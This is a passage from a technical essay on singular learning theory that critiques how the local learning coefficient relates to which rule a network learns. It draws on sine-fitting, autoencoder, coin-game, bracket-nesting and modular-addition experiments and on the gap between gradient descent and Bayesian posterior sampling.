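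Lakkapragada compared two architectures on fitting a sine wave and reports the opposite of what the counting argument suggests. A wide ReLU network, which was meant to memorise the data, had a lower estimated LLC than a linear regression on sine and cosine waves, which was meant to generalise. Lakkapragada mentions this in a footnote, without giving the data, and says that singular learning theory would predict it because the wide network has so many singularities.

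This network may not have memorised anything. The footnote doesn't include its error on new inputs, and a wide network can fit a sine wave smoothly. If it had stored $N$ training points so that each output could change independently, its exact LLC under the training loss would be $N/2$. The regression is linear in its parameters, so its LLC can't exceed $N/2$ on the same points. So either the ReLU network's outputs weren't independent or the sampler missed many shallow directions.

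Another of Lakkapragada's experiments has a related problem, because it changed the data and the size of the network together. It used autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it. Each input was a list of 100 numbers that varied in only $r$ directions, and the narrowest layer had $r$ neurons. The estimated LLC rose linearly with $r$, with an $R^2$ of 0.998. The number of weights, leaving out biases, is $25{,}600 + 256r$, which also rises linearly, so the result doesn't show whether the LLC rose because the data became more complex or because the network became larger. Varying the data while keeping the narrowest layer at one width would separate the two explanations.

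Bayesian statisticians compare free energies across models, so a comparison between architectures can be meaningful. But the formula leaves out terms that also differ between architectures, such as one that depends on how the prior spreads its weight, and training selects only among the solutions that one architecture can express. Cullen and colleagues found that the estimate grew in proportion to width even though networks of every width generalised, so a wide network that generalises could well have a higher estimate than a narrow one that has memorised.

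### When two rules fit the same data

The coefficient may not distinguish a good rule from a bad one, even when two networks have the same architecture and equal loss. Levine describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to move right instead of going to the coin, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

A two-parameter model has the same problem. Let $x$ be 1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and let the model output $b + wx$, where a positive output means "move right". If the coin is always on the right in training, the squared-error loss is $(b + w - 1)^2$. The model always moves right if $b = 1$ and $w = 0$, and moves towards the coin if $b = 0$ and $w = 1$. Both settings fit the training data perfectly and have an LLC of 1/2, but they produce opposite moves when the coin is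 on the left.

In this model, the encoding of the input decides what gradient descent learns. Suppose both parameters start at zero.

| Size of the coin's input | Learned $b$ | Learned $w$ | Output with the coin on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 (moves right) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 (undecided) |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 (moves left) |

The LLC is 1/2 in every row. Levine says that the encoding provably determines the outcome for linear policies, but that it is not known whether this holds for two-layer networks of finite width, even with only two hidden neurons.

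In a non-linear network the two rules can have different coefficients, but the intended rule needn't have the lower one. Wang and Murfet suggest that an agent may learn to go to a particular corner, where it usually finds cheese, because that policy is simpler to represent than going to the cheese. Levine likewise notes that the theory doesn't imply that the preferred solution is the intended one.

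### Two rules for brackets

Wang and Murfet's experiment with bracket strings is the most direct test of whether the LLC is related to which rule a network learns. A transformer is trained to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as properly nested or not. Half of the 200,000 training strings are properly nested, and the other half have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The training set leaves out strings such as `)(`, which have equal numbers but aren't nested, so the nesting rule and the counting rule both fit it perfectly.

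The omitted strings show which rule a model has learned, because a model that checks nesting rejects them and a model that counts accepts them. Wang and Murfet define out-of-distribution accuracy as the fraction of these strings that a model rejects. It is near 1 for the nesting rule and near 0 for the counting rule. Both kinds of model generalise in the sense used here, because both classify new strings from the training source correctly.

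Wang and Murfet started with 30 models that Li and colleagues had trained for *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). They wanted to find training strings that would make one rule more complex than the other. For each of 1,024 strings, they estimated how giving that string more weight would change the average loss around each model. They then compared the three models with the highest out-of-distribution accuracy (about 0.91 each) with the three lowest (0.111, 0.001 and 0).

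Two types of string stood out:

- *Almost nested* strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(())))`. Wang and Murfet expected these to raise the LLC of nesting models.
- *Almost equal* strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and the closing brackets are ahead for at least as much of the string as the opening ones, as in `))()`. These were supposed to raise the LLC of counting models.

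Both rules reject both types of string, so adding them to the training data gives a model no information about which rule is right. Wang and Murfet built one new dataset for each type, in which strings of that type replaced other incorrect strings. They measured the LLCs of 15 existing models on all three datasets, then trained 100 new models on each dataset, using ten random initialisations and ten orderings of the data.

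| | Original data | Almost nested | Almost equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings added | none | 18,300, two copies each | 19,000, four copies each |
| LLC of counting models | baseline | hardly changes | falls |
| LLC of nesting models | baseline | rises substantially | falls much more |
| Mean out-of-distribution accuracy of 100 new models | 0.310 | 0.004 | 0.497 |

The almost-nested strings worked as planned, and all 100 new models learned to count. The almost-equal strings lowered the LLC of counting models instead of raising it. But they lowered the LLC of nesting models even more, so the difference in LLC still shifted in favour of nesting, and more of the new models learned to nest.

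In both cases, the change in the LLC gap agreed with the change in what the models learned. This is encouraging, but random guessing would get both directions right one time in four. The added strings also change the gradients throughout training, which could favour one rule regardless of the LLC. For instance, the almost-nested strings may reward precise counting because the nesting goes wrong only at the end. It would help to test many more sets of strings, including some chosen without reference to the LLC.

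The changes to the data were also large. Among 100,000 random strings, about 500 are almost nested and 3,700 are almost equal. Wang and Murfet added 36,600 almost-nested strings, counting copies, and about 76,000 almost-equal ones. They think the almost-nested strings had the stronger effect because those strings were rarer to begin with. They also suggest that the almost-equal strings did not have the planned effect because their method assumes very small changes.

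### What a change of data does to the coefficient

The LLC of a solution depends on the data because the data determine the loss surface. Suppose a model outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and $x_2$ is always zero in training. The second weight can then take any value without changing the loss, and the LLC is 1/2. If $x_2$ is non-zero in some of the examples, however few, both weights have to keep their values, and the exact LLC is 1 even though the parameters and the function are the same.

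The bracket experiment is different, because it mainly changed how often certain strings occur. Suppose a solution has zero loss on every string that can occur. The average loss near that solution is a sum of non-negative losses, one for each string, weighted by how often the string occurs. Changing these frequencies while keeping them all above zero multiplies the sum by a factor that stays between two positive constants. That doesn't affect the exponent in the volume law, so the exact LLC stays the same.

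Almost-nested and almost-equal strings were already possible under the original distribution, so in this idealised case the exact LLC of each rule under the population loss would have been the same for all three datasets. Real networks only approach zero cross-entropy loss, so the argument is approximate. The measured changes therefore probably reflect changes in how steep the loss is. The estimate is sensitive to steepness because, with Wang and Murfet's settings for the bracket models, a direction contributes less than half its true value if the second derivative along it is below 5.

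The measurements still have some use, because with a finite amount of data, a basin's steepness also affects its free energy and so can change which rule has the highest posterior probability. But they can make the same rule look simple or complex depending on how often particular examples occur, even when the exact LLC doesn't change.

The almost-equal strings may have behaved unexpectedly partly because Wang and Murfet's prediction and their check on the 15 models concern different quantities. The prediction is about the average of the original loss when the new data determine the sampling. The check uses the new data for both the loss and the sampling. These two quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose new strings raise the second derivative in one direction from 5 to 10, and the original estimate for that direction is 0.25. The average of the original loss, on the same scale,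 falls to 0.17, while the estimate on the new data rises to 0.33. This difference can't be the whole explanation, since the almost-nested strings behaved as predicted.

### Does gradient descent prefer what the posterior prefers?

The posterior and gradient descent can favour different minima even in one dimension. The loss $(w+1)^2(w-1)^4$ has minima at −1 and 1, with a local maximum between them at −1/3. Close to each minimum, the loss grows roughly as the square of the distance from −1 and as the fourth power of the distance from 1, so the LLC is 1/2 at −1 and 1/4 at 1. Suppose the prior is uniform between −2 and 2, and gradient descent starts from a random point in the same range and takes very small steps.

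| | Ends at $w = -1$ | Ends at $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| LLC | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Posterior share, 1,000 examples | 6% | 94% |
| Posterior share, 1,000,000 examples | 1% | 99% |
| Share of gradient-descent runs | 42% | 58% |

The posterior increasingly favours the minimum with the lower LLC as the amount of data grows. Gradient descent reaches the minimum on whichever side of the hump it starts, so the percentage of runs that reach each minimum doesn't depend on the amount of data.

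The bracket models suggest a similar mismatch. With 200,000 training strings, a difference of 1 in the LLC multiplies the posterior odds by 200,000, so we'd expect nearly all the models to learn the same rule. Yet very roughly 30% of the new models trained on the original data learned nesting. A posterior split like this would require the free energies of the two rules to differ by less than 1 nat. That could happen by coincidence, but it seems more likely that the random initialisation and the order of the data influence which rule a model learns.

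In Bayesian learning, the posterior jumps between kinds of solution as the number of samples grows. In the interview with Filan, Murfet says one might expect similar jumps during training by gradient descent, but that no rigorous argument justifies this expectation, so researchers have to check it by experiment. He and his colleagues at first doubted that the jumps would appear even in toy systems, but then observed them there. He considers it unclear whether they matter in very large models.

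*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau, Murfet and colleagues, 2023) uses the LLC to study both kinds of jump in the tiny networks whose weights form polygons. Cullen and colleagues cite it in support of the link between the posterior and gradient descent, but note that it doesn't derive the delay in grokking. The transitions in these networks show up in the training loss, so they test the trade-off between loss and complexity better than they test the choice between two solutions that fit equally well.

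### Opposing staircases

Levine treats the link between Watanabe's theory and gradient descent as an open problem, under the name "opposing staircases". The proposal is to start with deep linear networks, where researchers can describe training exactly. If the initial weights are small and suitably aligned, a two-layer network learns the components of the target separately. The learned strength $a$ of a component with target strength $s$ follows

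$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a),$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. With $\tau = 1$ and a starting value of 0.001, a component of strength 1 is half learned at time 3.5 and one of strength 0.5 at time 6.2. The training loss therefore falls in steps, with the strongest components first.

The conjecture is that complexity rises in steps as the loss falls. Proving or refuting it first requires a definition of complexity that works on the flat stretches between drops in the loss. There the network is near a saddle, a point from which the loss can fall in some directions and rise in others, and the usual definition of the LLC applies only at a minimum. Levine suggests a possible replacement based on the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the saddle's loss, above or below. The exponent would again measure how fast this volume shrinks as $\varepsilon$ decreases.

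We can try this on the smallest network, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(s - ab)^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are now the two weights. Near the saddle at $a = b = 0$, the loss differs from its saddle value by about $s|ab|$. The region where this difference is below $\varepsilon$ has an area proportional to $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so the exponent is 1. At a minimum, where $ab = s$, the exponent is 1/2. The proposed measure of complexity is therefore lower at the minimum than at the saddle, even though the loss is lower there too.

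The exponent is at most 1 at any saddle, however large the network is and however many components it has learned. This is because the points with exactly the saddle's loss form a surface that separates higher losses from lower ones, so the volume within $\varepsilon$ of that loss can't shrink faster than $\varepsilon$. If complexity does rise in a staircase, it probably needs a different definition. Levine also suggests running the existing LLC estimator along a simulated staircase, which is possible because the estimator returns a number at any parameters.

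### The learning rate can decide

The case in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* where a high learning rate led to a memorising solution is part of a wider pattern. Yuandong Tian trained networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on addition with moduli of 23, 71 and 127, with close to the minimum data needed for generalisation. Averaged over 15 seeds, small learning rates were more likely to produce generalising solutions, while large ones were more likely to produce memorising solutions.

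Tian's explanation uses an energy that measures how strongly a hidden neuron's output is related to the right answer on the training examples. While the neurons learn independently, each climbs towards a local maximum of this energy. If the network trains on the whole table and the modulus $p$ is odd, every local maximum is a wave of a single frequency, which is what the rotation mechanism needs. These maxima remain when the network trains on a random sample of the table, provided the sample size is at least on the order of $p\log p$. With too few examples, memorising maxima appear, and near the boundary both kinds can exist. A neuron near a wave stays close to it if the training steps are small, but large steps can move it to a memorising maximum with higher energy.

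This is difficult to explain with the LLC alone. The learning rate isn't part of the loss, so changing it doesn't change the exact LLC of any solution. If both kinds of solution are available at both learning rates, something other than their LLCs must determine which one the network learns.

A larger learning rate makes training noisier, which could act like sampling at a higher temperature. For two solutions with equal loss, the posterior odds are roughly $(n\beta)^{\Delta\lambda}$, where $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference in LLC. These odds favour the lower LLC whenever $n\beta$ is above 1, and temperature changes only how strongly. Temperature could therefore explain Tian's result only if the two solutions differ in loss, or if the terms that the formula leaves out are large. It is also possible that the memorising solutions in these networks have the lower LLC, since Tian didn't measure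 it.

### Gradient descent as approximate sampling

The main defence of the theory is that noisy gradient descent roughly samples from a posterior, much like the SGLD chains used to estimate the LLC. Ordinary training is also noisy, because each step uses a random batch of examples. Cullen and colleagues cite Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) for the claim that training with a constant step size often approximates sampling from a posterior at some temperature. Levine adds that Khan and Rue derive gradient descent and many other training methods as approximations to one Bayesian update rule.

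Wang and Murfet cite *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (Mingard and colleagues, 2021) as support for the hypothesis that gradient descent follows the posterior, and they regard their own retraining results as further evidence. Cullen and colleagues say that a complete theoretical connection is still missing.

The approximation is weakest when a network has fitted its training data, which is the case that matters most for memorisation. With squared error, a network that fits every training example exactly has zero gradient on each of them, so the noise from sampling batches disappears. Without weight decay, training stops at the first exact fit it reaches, whether that solution memorises or generalises. Weight decay can keep the weights changing, but it pulls them towards smaller values, which needn't mean a lower LLC. With cross-entropy, some noise remains, but it becomes very small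 as the network's predicted probabilities for the correct labels approach 1.

Even with the right kind of noise, sampling can take far too long. The time to cross a barrier grows roughly as the exponential of $n\beta$ times the barrier's height. At $n\beta = 556$, a barrier of 0.1 nats gives a factor of about $10^{24}$. Networks that grok reach a generalising solution in a reasonable time, so their path to it presumably has little or no barrier. Whether such a path exists depends on the loss surface between the two solutions, which neither solution's LLC measures.

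The bracket task could test the defence more strictly. We could make many datasets, each favouring one rule to a different degree, and train a hundred models on each. If training approximates posterior sampling and the two rules have equal loss, the log odds between them should be linear in the difference between their LLCs. A slope near $\log(n\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the effective inverse temperature of training, would be much stronger evidence than two changes in the right direction.
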